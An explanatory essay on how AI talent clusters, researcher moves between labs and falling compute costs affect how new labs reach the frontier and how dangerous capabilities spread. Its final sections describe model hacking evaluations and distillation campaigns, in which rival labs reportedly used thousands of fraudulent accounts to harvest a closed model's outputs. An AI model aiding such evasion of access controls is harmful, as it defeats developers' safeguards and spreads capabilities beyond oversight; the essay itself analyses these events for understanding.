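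Route 128 was also a cluster, so proximity could not explain the difference. Saxenian attributes it to how the firms behaved. In Silicon Valley, engineers changed employers often, discussed their work with people at rival companies, and bought parts from nearby specialists. The large firms on Route 128 made most things themselves and kept their work secret. DEC, a minicomputer maker and the largest of these firms, shunned people who left. Saxenian could find only one successful spin-out from DEC, Data General, while former managers of Hewlett-Packard started more than 18 firms in Silicon Valley between 1974 and 1984.

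Her main example of what this meant for newcomers is the competition between Apollo and Sun Microsystems. Apollo, on Route 128, pioneered the engineering workstation, a powerful desktop computer, in 1980 and designed its own processor and operating system. Sun started in Silicon Valley two years later. Its founders, who were in their twenties, adopted UNIX, an existing operating system, because they doubted that anyone would buy a machine custom-designed by graduate students. They bought nearly all the components from other companies, so Sun did little manufacturing itself beyond prototypes, final assembly and testing. Sun released four generations of major products in its first five years and sold its workstations for half the price of Apollo's. By 1989 Apollo had fallen to fourth place, and Hewlett-Packard bought it.

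Two engineers who had worked on both coasts gave Saxenian rough estimates of how much faster work went in Silicon Valley. Jeffrey Kalb, who moved west from DEC to found a computer company, said he could bring a product to market 20–30% faster there. Tom Furlong, who ran a workstation group for DEC in Palo Alto, said the same job took twice as long in Massachusetts. These are the impressions of people who had chosen to move west, and both were talking about hardware, where waiting for a disk drive can delay everything else.

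Venture capital also moved west. During the 1980s, companies in Massachusetts received about $3 billion, 75% of what the region's funds had raised. Companies in northern California received $9 billion, 130% of what funds there had raised, so investors elsewhere made up the difference.

Martin Kenney and Urs von Burg disputed the explanation. They argued that Silicon Valley did better because it had semiconductors, which have far more uses than the minicomputers Route 128 had specialised in. In their view, the two regions were on different technological paths from the day William Shockley moved to Palo Alto. They also treated established companies and research labs as one economy, and the venture capitalists and other services that support new firms as another.

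Saxenian (1999), in *Comment on Kenney and von Burg, ‘Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence’*, replied that a path explains a region's development only if some mechanism keeps the region on it. Route 128 had its own advanced chip makers, but its firms did little with them. She also rejected the idea that large companies and startups form two separate economies, because people moved back and forth between them and engineers at large companies invested in startups. Her best evidence comes from computer networking. Route 128 had many networking startups with excellent technology, and some of them had more customers than their western rivals. But by the mid-1990s, the Silicon Valley companies Cisco, 3Com and Ascend dominated the business.

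The networking case counts against Kenney and von Burg's version, but it doesn't prove Saxenian's. By the 1990s Silicon Valley was much the larger cluster, so size alone might explain why it did better. Two regions are too few to separate the effect of openness from that of size, luck or law, such as California's restrictions on non-competes. Skilled people also moved to more successful companies. When Sun overtook Apollo, more than a dozen Apollo managers went to work for Sun, which widened the gap whatever had caused it.

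If Saxenian is right, how much a new lab gains from its neighbours depends on whether their staff talk and change jobs. Frontier labs today are secretive, as DEC was, but their staff leave often, as they do in Silicon Valley.

### Do larger clusters make people more productive?

Able people move to clusters anyway, so high output in a cluster may say little about the place. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, tried to separate the two with data on 109,846 inventors. The ten largest clusters in computer science held 69% of the country's inventors in that field. His basic estimate relates an inventor's patents in a year to the size of her cluster, meaning the inventors in the same field and city:

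ln(patents) = α ln(cluster size) + controls.

He found α = 0.0676, so an inventor whose cluster doubles in size would produce about 5% more patents (2<sup>0.0676</sup> ≈ 1.048), and one who moves to a cluster ten times as large would produce about 17% more.

The controls compare each inventor with herself at other times, so people who are always prolific don't distort the result. But someone might move to a big cluster just as her career takes off, so Moretti also looked at patenting in the years before and after inventors moved. A local subsidy might both enlarge a cluster and raise patenting, so he used an instrument, a variable that should affect patenting only through cluster size. He based it on changes in the number of inventors in other cities, which a local subsidy shouldn't influence.

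Both safeguards failed when Wiebe (2026) replicated the study in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*. Wiebe showed that Moretti's before-and-after test didn't use the change in cluster size that a move brings, and he found no effect after correcting this. In the code for the instrument, the data weren't sorted by city, so the program calculated some of the changes by subtracting one city's figure from another's. With this error fixed, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

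Cluster size could still have an effect, because the data may record some moves that never happened, which would push the estimate towards zero. Wiebe's blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* describes eight further problems. Correcting one makes the link between size and patenting much stronger in the largest clusters, which would matter for the Bay Area if the link were causal. Correcting another reverses Moretti's finding on quality, so that larger clusters are associated with less-cited patents. The 0.0676 figure is best read as a correlation.

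Even if an inventor in a cluster ten times as large produces 17% more, that would not make entry much cheaper. A new firm gains nothing from hiring her there once pay is also 17% higher.

### Measuring chance meetings

In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) studied only people who already worked in Silicon Valley, which avoided the question of who moves there. They used smartphone location data from September 2016 to November 2017 to identify about 51,500 workers at 18,360 establishments of firms that patent. They counted two people from different buildings as meeting if both spent at least ten minutes of the same half-hour in the same square, about 150 metres on each side. Each pair counted separately, so three people from one firm and two from another in a café together made six meetings.

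For each pair of establishments *i* and *j*, the economists divided these meetings by the number that could have taken place, given whose phones were sending data at the time. They then related the result, M<sub>ij</sub>, to C<sub>ij</sub>, the number of times that patent applications from *i* cited work from *j* about six months later:

arcsinh(C<sub>ij</sub>) = β ln(M<sub>ij</sub>) + controls.

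The function on the left behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero, the number of citations for most pairs. The controls include the distance between the two establishments and how often each one cites and is cited overall.

Firms that work on similar things may both cite each other and arrange meetings, so a positive β could mean that shared interests cause both. To address this, Atkin and his colleagues looked at the firms' neighbours. Suppose a chip designer is next door to a toy company, and a software firm across the valley is next door to a maker of surgical tools. If the toy makers and the surgical-tool makers often end up in the same places, the roads, cafés and housing between the two sites probably bring the chip designers and programmers together too, regardless of what anyone is inventing. The economists used only neighbours whose industries neither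 cite nor supply each other, and ignored meetings within 5 kilometres of either establishment, in case a firm had chosen its location because of the company nearby.

By one estimate, cutting face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley by a quarter would reduce citations between its establishments by about 8%. If a quarter of office workers worked from home, meetings would fall by an estimated 17% and citations by 5.2%.

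This is better evidence than Moretti's that proximity spreads knowledge, though it covers less. The phone data can't show whether two people spoke, and a citation shows that an inventor knew of earlier work, not that it saved her money. Since everyone studied was in Silicon Valley, the study can't measure how much a firm elsewhere misses. Atkin and colleagues warn that the effect may be smaller in other technology regions, where people mix less. The most valuable thing one AI researcher could tell another, such as which training method her lab gave up on, may never appear in a patent.

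### What a new lab has to pay for

A new lab needs staff, compute, data, premises and legal work. How much a dense region helps depends on how the lab divides its money among them. Two companies that announced funding in 2026 had very different amounts to divide. Elorian, in Palo Alto, is building AI that understands images better. Former DeepMind researcher Andrew Dai co-founded the company, which had raised $55 million by April, according to Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026). Humans& raised $480 million in its first round.

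Compute is the item with the clearest price. Axios reported in late 2025 that training a frontier-sized model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and soon perhaps close to $1 billion. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power. At that rate, Humans& could afford a little over three months and Elorian 11 days. Elorian can only exist because a specialised model needs far less compute.

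The table shows how each company might spend its money over two years. The totals are real, but the breakdown is assumed for illustration. The compute figure for Humans& is set at the price of one frontier-sized model.

| Item | Elorian | Humans& | What a dense region changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $30 million (25 people at $600,000 a year) | $120 million (60 people at $1 million a year) | Quicker hiring, higher pay |
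| Compute | $17 million | $300 million | Almost nothing in the price |
| Data | $4 million | $40 million | Little, since data travels easily |
| Premises | $2 million | $10 million | Higher rent |
| Legal work | $2 million | $10 million | Less time spent on routine contracts |
| Total | $55 million | $480 million | |

If being near other labs let each company finish 20% sooner, the lower end of Kalb's range, each would save a fifth of what it would have spent on staff and premises. That is $6.4 million for Elorian, or 12% of everything it raised, and $26 million for Humans&, or 5%. They would save almost nothing on compute, because a training run needs about the same amount of computing whenever it starts, and the chips may be in another state.

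Higher pay and rents can cancel even this saving. If a company finishes in 80% of the time but pays 25% more per month, it spends as much as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A premium of that size is quite possible. National Law Review's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026) describes startups competing with the large labs for engineers, with packages of salary, shares, milestone awards and retention payments. AI companies were also the main reason San Francisco had its strongest growth in office leasing in nearly six years in early 2026, according to 商傳媒. A company that only breaks even still has its model months earlier, which may be worth a lot in a fast-moving field.

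Density can affect compute costs indirectly, through the people a startup can hire. In the table, Humans& can afford only one large training run. Someone who has seen a run fail in the same way at her old lab could save the company more than it will ever spend on rent. Rethink Priorities found the same trade-off between expertise and compute for GPT-3.

The larger effect is probably on fundraising. Nvidia, which makes the chips, and GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, both invested in Humans&, and CNA notes that Nvidia often takes stakes in startups that rely on its hardware. If the $4.48 billion valuation includes the new money, the investors received only about 11% of the company for their $480 million. A founder far from the Bay Area can rent the same chips at about the same price, but she may have to give up more of her company to pay for them, or may fail to raise the money at all.

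## How technical know-how moves with researchers

A lab that hires a researcher from a rival gets her skill and some knowledge of what the rival tried. Knowing what failed may be the most valuable part, because labs publish some of the methods that worked but very few of the ones they gave up on, so their competitors repeat the same mistakes. Suppose ten methods look equally promising, only one works, and a fair test of each costs $2 million in compute. A lab that tests them in random order will need 5.5 tests on average, or $11 million. If a recruit remembers that six of them failed, the lab has four left to try and will need 2.5 tests on average, or $5 million, which saves it $6 million even if she doesn't explain how any of the methods work.

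She also knows which settings work at scale. For example, engineers have to choose a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. They usually look for a good value on small, cheap models, but that value can ruin a model a hundred times larger. Someone who has trained large models knows roughly where to start. She can also judge a run while it is still going, as the K2-V2 team did when it decided which spikes in the loss were malignant. If she doesn't recognise a problem, she may know whom to ask.

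Some of this know-how goes out of date quickly. A learning rate for last year's model design may be useless for this year's, but the habit of checking the right things when a training run goes wrong probably lasts for most of a career.

### Evidence from engineers' patents

Nobody can record everything a recruit tells her new colleagues, so economists have looked for traces of it in patent citations. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of knowledge and the mobility of engineers in regional networks*, tracked the careers of major patent holders and citations to important semiconductor patents. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that engineers' moves between firms influenced how it spread within a region. This fits Saxenian's view that proximity helps firms mainly when their staff talk and change jobs.

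*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined when firms learn most from the people they hire, using the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to pass to the new employer if the employer depended less on its own past technology, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and if she worked outside its core area. A new AI lab has almost no past technology, so it should learn easily. An established lab that hires a rival's language-model expert to work on its own language models may learn less than it expects for what it pays her.

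### How economists measure the gain

Patent citations can't show that an engineer talked her new firm out of a bad idea, and studies of AI workers mostly measure productivity instead. They start from a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output Y to its capital K and its labour L:

Y = A K<sup>α</sup> L<sup>γ</sup>.

A is total factor productivity, which covers everything that lets one firm produce more than another from the same inputs. After taking logarithms, economists can add a measure of talent, T, and estimate its effect from data on many firms:

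ln Y = α ln K + γ ln L + δ ln T + controls.

If δ is 0.1, a firm with 1% more talent produces about 0.1% more from the same capital and labour. But the equation doesn't show whether the talent or the higher output came first. A firm may hire more AI experts because it expects a good few years.

### Hiring from firms that use AI

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used this method to find out whether a firm benefits from the AI investments of the companies it hires from. They searched 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for terms such as "neural network", which gave them about 1.2 million AI workers, and traced these people's moves among some 16,000 American companies. They had sales figures only for the 3,502 listed companies in the data. For each of these, T is what they call the AI pool:

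AI pool = Σ<sub>i</sub> (AI staff<sub>i</sub> / all staff<sub>i</sub>) × p<sub>i</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from firm i. Suppose a retailer hires ten AI workers, eight from a bank where 1% of the staff work on AI and two from a software firm where 6% do. Its AI pool is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%.

Wang and his colleagues found a δ of 0.005, so doubling the AI pool was associated with about 0.35% more sales. Earlier studies of ordinary IT workers found effects four to six times larger. Wang's team still concludes that AI spillovers are two to three times those of IT, because it adjusts for the smaller number of AI workers. They make up about 0.2% of the workforce, against 2% for IT workers. Multiplying the AI effect by ten to allow for this gives 0.05, which is 1.7 to 2.5 times the 0.02–0.03 usually found for IT. An AI recruit may therefore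 bring larger spillovers than an IT recruit, but the total effect on a typical listed company in this period was small.

Their more surprising result is that the benefit seemed to come only from recruits whose old employers had few layers of management for their size or ran many experiments. When they added a measure of either trait to the equation, the plain AI pool no longer had a significant effect. They think people at such firms do more kinds of work, and so learn how to make AI useful as well as how to build it. Recruits from these firms did list more roles in their job titles and got larger pay rises when they moved. Frontier labs experiment constantly, so if the result is right, their former staff should be unusually good at bringing know-how to a new employer.

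The measures behind this result are weak, though. Wang and colleagues define flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, and they recognise at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 people and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a startup with 30 people and three levels scores 10, so the measure mostly reflects company size. The finding may only mean that recruits from large companies bring more with them, as earlier researchers had found for ordinary IT. To measure experimentation, Wang and colleagues counted staff whose job descriptions included terms such as "A/B testing", but also "verification" and "lab technician", so a drug company could score well without experimenting on its products the way a software startup does. When they included both traits in one equation, only flatness still mattered.

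The economists also compared different firms in the same industry rather than the same firm over time. A well-run company might both sell more and attract recruits from better places, even if the recruits taught it nothing. So they used differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, the contract terms that stop departing staff from joining a rival. Enforcement in the states that recruits come from should affect whom a company can hire, but not otherwise affect its sales. The effect remained positive and grew somewhat, though they draw conclusions only from its direction. They also repeated the main analysis without companies based in California, which bans non-competes, and the results hardly changed. But the remaining companies could still hire people from California, so something else about Californian recruits might still explain the effect.

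### Students of elite scientists

Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, studied a much smaller group. They identified about 2,000 of the world's most cited AI scientists and traced the doctoral students and postdocs they had trained, about 22,000 of whom took jobs in the United States. They then counted how many of these graduates each listed company had hired so far. Unlike Wang and his colleagues, they compared each company with itself in other years, so that a company that was always well run wouldn't distort the result.

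In their preliminary paper, the economists report that companies that hired elite graduates became 8–13% more productive. Their detailed estimates of δ range from 0.062 to 0.13, which they interpret as a gain of 6.2–13% when a company doubles its number of elite graduates. This slightly overstates the gain. Doubling is associated with 4.4–9.4% more output, because 2<sup>0.062</sup> is about 1.044 and 2<sup>0.13</sup> is about 1.094. The estimate for all industries together, allowing for research spending, is 0.102, or about 7.3% per doubling.

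That is still too large to be the effect of hiring alone. A company with one elite graduate doubles its number by hiring a second. If the company adds $1 billion of value a year, the second graduate would be worth $73 million a year. A few people may be worth that much, but companies more likely hire elite graduates when they are already investing heavily in AI and doing well. Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They tried to establish causation by comparing companies before and after their first AI patent with similar companies that had none, but they didn't make the same comparison for a company's first elite recruit.

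In their data, the share of these graduates in industry who worked at the largest technology companies rose from about 10% in 2010 to 20.9% in 2023, so nearly four in five still worked elsewhere. Elite training has therefore spread fairly widely. But these graduates brought what they had learned at university, where most research is eventually published, while a researcher who leaves a frontier lab has seen work that may never be published.

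### Where AI workers go

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to map how AI workers moved between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022 (*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*). The top tenth of hiring companies received 55.8% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The share for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring became more concentrated but remained less concentrated than other hiring.

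Companies that had already hired many AI workers also found it easier to hire more. Li and his colleagues fitted a model in which a company's chance of getting the next recruit is proportional to k<sup>a</sup>, where k is the number it has hired so far. For AI workers, they estimated a at 1.046 in the United States and 1.239 in Southeast Asia. An American company with twice as many past hires as another was therefore about 2.06 times as likely to get the next recruit, and a company in Southeast Asia about 2.36 times. For other workers, a was slightly below 1 everywhere.

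The leading companies changed often, however. Li and his colleagues scored each company with PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it hires from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, 72.6% of the companies in the top tenth for AI workers were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other workers. In Southeast Asia the figures were 32.0% and 79.8%. Some of this turnover is probably noise. AI workers are rare, so a few moves can lift a company into the top tenth or push it out, and chance would have the most influence where the fewest people move.

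Companies with a better position in the network also tended to be worth more. Li and colleagues found that companies were worth about 2.3% more the year after their score rose by one standard deviation. Among 136 companies that had risen sharply in the ranking, value rose by about 10% relative to similar companies, but earnings did not clearly rise. Investors may have expected the recruits' knowledge to increase earnings later. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same good prospects may instead have attracted both investors and staff.

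These three studies can't show whether researchers carry frontier capabilities from lab to lab. Li's data end in 2022 and Wang's in 2023, before most of today's neolabs existed. All three studies measure outcomes only for listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Productivity and market value also don't measure how capable a company's models are. SSI could reach the frontier without selling anything, while a supermarket chain that uses AI to order the right amount of milk becomes more productive but gets no closer to the frontier.

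### How quickly new labs reached the frontier

The histories of individual labs bear more directly on the question, although there are few of them. One simple measure is how long each lab took to reach first or second place in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. Anthropic released its first model, Claude 1.0, in March 2023, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and by May it ranked second to OpenAI's GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI took first place with Grok 3 in February 2025.

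The staff origins in the table come partly from *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), which mapped the careers of about 60 leading people at around 40 AI organisations. Capital in the table means money from announced deals and funding rounds.

| Lab | Start | Origin of core staff | Capital | Months to first or second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2021 | OpenAI | Over $0.7 billion by 2022 | 27 |
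| xAI | March 2023 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About $12 billion by the end of 2024 | 23 |
| Mistral | May 2023 | Google DeepMind and Meta | About €0.5 billion in 2023 | Not reached |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Mainly OpenAI | About $8 billion | Not reached after 28 months |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | OpenAI | Over $2 billion | Not reached after 20 months |
| Meta's rebuilt lab | June 2025 | Scale AI, OpenAI and others | $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, plus pay and chips | 10 months to its first model, Muse Spark |

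The Arena measures which models voters prefer, which isn't the same as how good the models are at difficult or dangerous tasks. It ranked only a few models in May 2023, so second place was easier to reach then than it is now. The entry for Meta shows the time to Muse Spark's release in April 2026, not to a place in the ranking.

Know-how seems at first to matter a great deal, because both labs that reached the top hired people from OpenAI. Anthropic's founders included Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked out scaling laws at OpenAI, the formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Fletcher and Khan point out that these laws became the foundation of Anthropic's strategy. OpenAI had published them in 2020, so any lab could have used them, but Anthropic also had people who had already seen the predictions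 hold for a very large model.

But Thinking Machines had people like this too. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz had led post-training for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. John Schulman, whom Fletcher and Khan call the main architect of training models on human feedback, became chief scientist. Probably few new companies have started with as much recent knowledge of how to build a leading model, so if know-how were enough, Thinking Machines should have been among the fastest.

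xAI had a weaker team, at least in Fletcher and Khan's opinion. They argue that its founders didn't share a coherent research programme, and that the experience Igor Babuschkin brought from DeepMind was never put to systematic use. Yet xAI took less time than Anthropic. It had also raised about 17 times as much money, which suggests that a lab can make up for some missing expertise by buying more chips. Another explanation is that it started two years later, when much more about large language models was public. Capability also spreads through papers, open-weight models and independent work, as at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, so a later entrant needs to bring less with it.

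Meta's rebuilt lab released its first model after ten months. Meta already had data centres, chips and a large AI staff when it hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to run the lab, so we can't separate the new recruits' effect on that timeline from the effect of Meta's existing resources.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. Mistral had far less money than the others, and Thinking Machines lost several of its founders. SSI doesn't plan to release anything short of superintelligence, so it may have made progress that public rankings don't show. In FutureSearch's median forecasts, SSI and Thinking Machines each reach the frontier about seven years after their founding, compared with about two years for Anthropic and xAI.

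In all six cases money, computing power and experienced people arrived together, partly because investors were backing the people. A better test would compare groups that left the same lab at about the same time with very different amounts of funding. The recent wave of neolabs may eventually make this comparison possible, if enough of them release models.

### Moves between established labs

Researchers also carry know-how between labs that are already at or near the frontier. In June 2026, two of Google DeepMind's best-known researchers announced within days of each other that they were leaving for rivals. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had brought back from Character.AI in a reported $2.7 billion deal, went to OpenAI. John Jumper went to Anthropic. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alphabet's shares fell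 more than 5% the following Monday, a drop that *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) attributes to the news.

Neither man said publicly why he was leaving. Kahn doubts money was the main reason and thinks Jumper must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which plans to do more in biology. If Song, Almeida and Wu's results apply to AI, Anthropic may learn more from Jumper than OpenAI does from Shazeer. Anthropic is best known for language models, so Jumper's knowledge of proteins is new to it, while OpenAI already has hundreds of people who know how to build the kind of model Shazeer works on. But Shazeer also knows what Google tried and abandoned in language models, which patents don't record.

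Many researchers move back and forth between companies. Kyle Kosic left OpenAI to co-found xAI in 2023 and returned a year later. Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI vice president, co-founded Thinking Machines and left it in the summer of 2026. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Several of the researchers Meta had recruited at great expense also left quickly, some of them for OpenAI. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI over its recruiting.

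Researchers who move between labs don't always use their technical know-how in the new job. Kahn reports that Zoph, who had once led post-training at OpenAI, returned in January 2026 as head of enterprise sales and had left again by June. A count of moves between labs therefore overstates how much know-how gets used.

Even so, it is hard for a large lab to keep a method to itself for long. The founders of Anthropic had spent two to four years at OpenAI, and those of Thinking Machines three to four on average. If people stay for four years on average, about a quarter leave each year. Suppose one in five of those joins a rival, which gives each person a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. If 50 people know a method, the chance that at least one of them joins a rival within a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92%. If only five people know it, the chance is 23%. This calculation is rough because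 it treats departures as independent and most people know only part of a method. Still, it shows why a lab might restrict its most important results to a small group, even though that makes them less useful to the rest of the lab.

Moves like these help the hiring lab without creating a new AI developer. The lab that loses a researcher keeps much of her knowledge, because her colleagues share it, but her departure hurts it in other ways. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and on teams that work together for long periods, and that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. Constant movement could therefore make the leading labs more alike while slowing some of their work.

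It is also unclear how much researchers' moves contribute to a lab's rise or fall. When Shazeer and Jumper left, Google's best models were often outside the top five in public rankings, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese labs. Current and former employees described DeepMind to Kahn as bureaucratic and risk-averse. Losing its best researchers may have caused the lab to fall behind, or they may have left because it already had.

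## Whether dangerous capabilities spread this way

Technical know-how can't help anyone attack a computer network until somebody uses it to build a model. A spin-out needs skill, compute and data to build a model with a dangerous capability. An outsider can misuse that model only if the company releases it, the company sells access without good safeguards, or someone steals it.

### Where most spin-outs stop

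Founders from frontier labs usually have much of the skill they need. They can also get most of the data, because general-purpose models learn largely from public text and code, though a new lab lacks records of how millions of customers use its products. Most new labs are limited by compute, because one frontier-sized training run may soon cost about as much as the average new lab has raised in total. Spending everything on one run would leave nothing for staff or a second attempt. Many founders therefore choose a narrower product or build on other companies' models.

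At least one spin-out, Anthropic, has built a model with a dangerous capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in these skills that the institute had ever seen. But Anthropic built its model five years after its founders left OpenAI, with far more money and staff than they started with, so it's unclear from this case how much of the capability came from what they brought with them. No documented case links any of the newer spin-outs, such as SSI, Thinking Machines or Reflection, to a dangerous capability.

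### What falling costs change

Compute is a barrier that gets lower every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain who benefits. In their model, a lab invests *i* dollars in a training run. The price performance of its hardware, f<sub>h</sub>, determines how many operations this money buys, and the efficiency of its algorithms, f<sub>a</sub>, determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

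p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)).

As both functions improve over time, any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more labs can reach it (the access effect). Any given budget also buys a better model, so the labs that spend the most keep reaching new levels first (the performance effect). Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at the labs that spend the most and later at smaller labs.

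Falling training costs give a rough estimate of the delay. Pilz and colleagues cite research in which AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for an image-recognition task every nine months. Together these cut the cost of a given result by a factor of 2<sup>1/2</sup> × 2<sup>12/9</sup>, or about 3.6, each year. Actual prices have fallen at a similar rate. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 a year.

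Suppose a dangerous capability takes a $1 billion training run with the leading lab's methods, and the best public methods need four times as much compute. The table shows how long various developers would have to wait before they could afford it. The budgets and the factor of four are assumptions.

| Developer | Training budget | Methods | Cost at the start | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $1 billion | Its own | $1 billion | None |
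| Spin-out with exceptional funding | $1 billion | The leading lab's | $1 billion | None |
| Spin-out with ordinary funding | $100 million | The leading lab's | $1 billion | 22 months |
| Startup with no link to the lab | $100 million | Public | $4 billion | 35 months |
| University group | $5 million | Public | $4 billion | 63 months |

The founders' knowledge gets the ordinary spin-out there 13 months earlier than the unconnected startup, but the spin-out still waits 22 months because it has less money than its parent. It also won't have caught up by then. Large developers have been doubling their spending on training about every two years. If the leading lab keeps doing this, after 22 months it can train with about 19 times as much effective compute as the spin-out, up from ten times at the start.

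These figures probably overstate how well the spin-out would do, because they assume that its methods keep improving as fast as its parent's. The value of the founders' knowledge also depends heavily on the assumption that the parent's secret methods cut the compute needed by a factor of four. If they only halved it, they would save the spin-out between six and seven months.

Specialised models are an exception. AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could contribute to biological weapons. A small spin-out could afford a model like that from the start. Leaders also lose their advantage on tasks where, past some point, a better model is no more useful. A model that can already do serious damage remains dangerous even if a rival has a better one.

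The delay is still useful if defenders act during it. A leading lab's model can find software flaws, and the software's owners can fix them, before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model may not quickly find a cure for something a weaker model helped design.

### Routes that don't need former staff

Pilz and colleagues say in a footnote that efficiency gains now spread mainly through employees who change companies, because frontier labs no longer publish even basic details of their models. They give no measurements, and their reason was stronger in 2023 than it is today, because labs with open-weight models have since published detailed accounts of how they trained those models. A new lab can read these accounts without hiring anyone.

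Open weights give the user even more, because the model is already trained. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate was three months.

AISI tested the hacking ability of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and concluded that they trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before. The models also attacked a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly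 seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier even then, so it trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this test.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI gives these results less weight than those from the short tasks. It also warns that the comparison can't be used to predict whether open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months on Epoch's hacking index, based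 on the newer GLM-5.3.

Even seven months is much shorter than the roughly two years that the fastest spin-outs, Anthropic and xAI, needed to catch up with the leaders. Someone who only wants to use a capability would usually do better to wait for an open model than to hire people who could build one. Former frontier-lab staff matter more to a company that wants to advance the frontier.

Capabilities can also spread through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A rival can distill a closed model by sending it many thousands of questions about, say, programming, and training its own model on the answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. The rival needs compute and competent engineers, but nobody who knows how the original lab trained its model.

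The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In it, the company claims that three Chinese labs had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and says account data led it to specific DeepSeek researchers. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives earlier that month. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's claims when CNN published Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

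In June Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign against it so far. A Chinese AI expert called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder", as quoted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In July US officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

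*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. This is a fair point about the technique, but it doesn't answer the charge that the labs used fake accounts and broke the terms of service. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports another reply, from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 went public only 15 days before Kimi K3. That is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could be long enough to improve a nearly finished one. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

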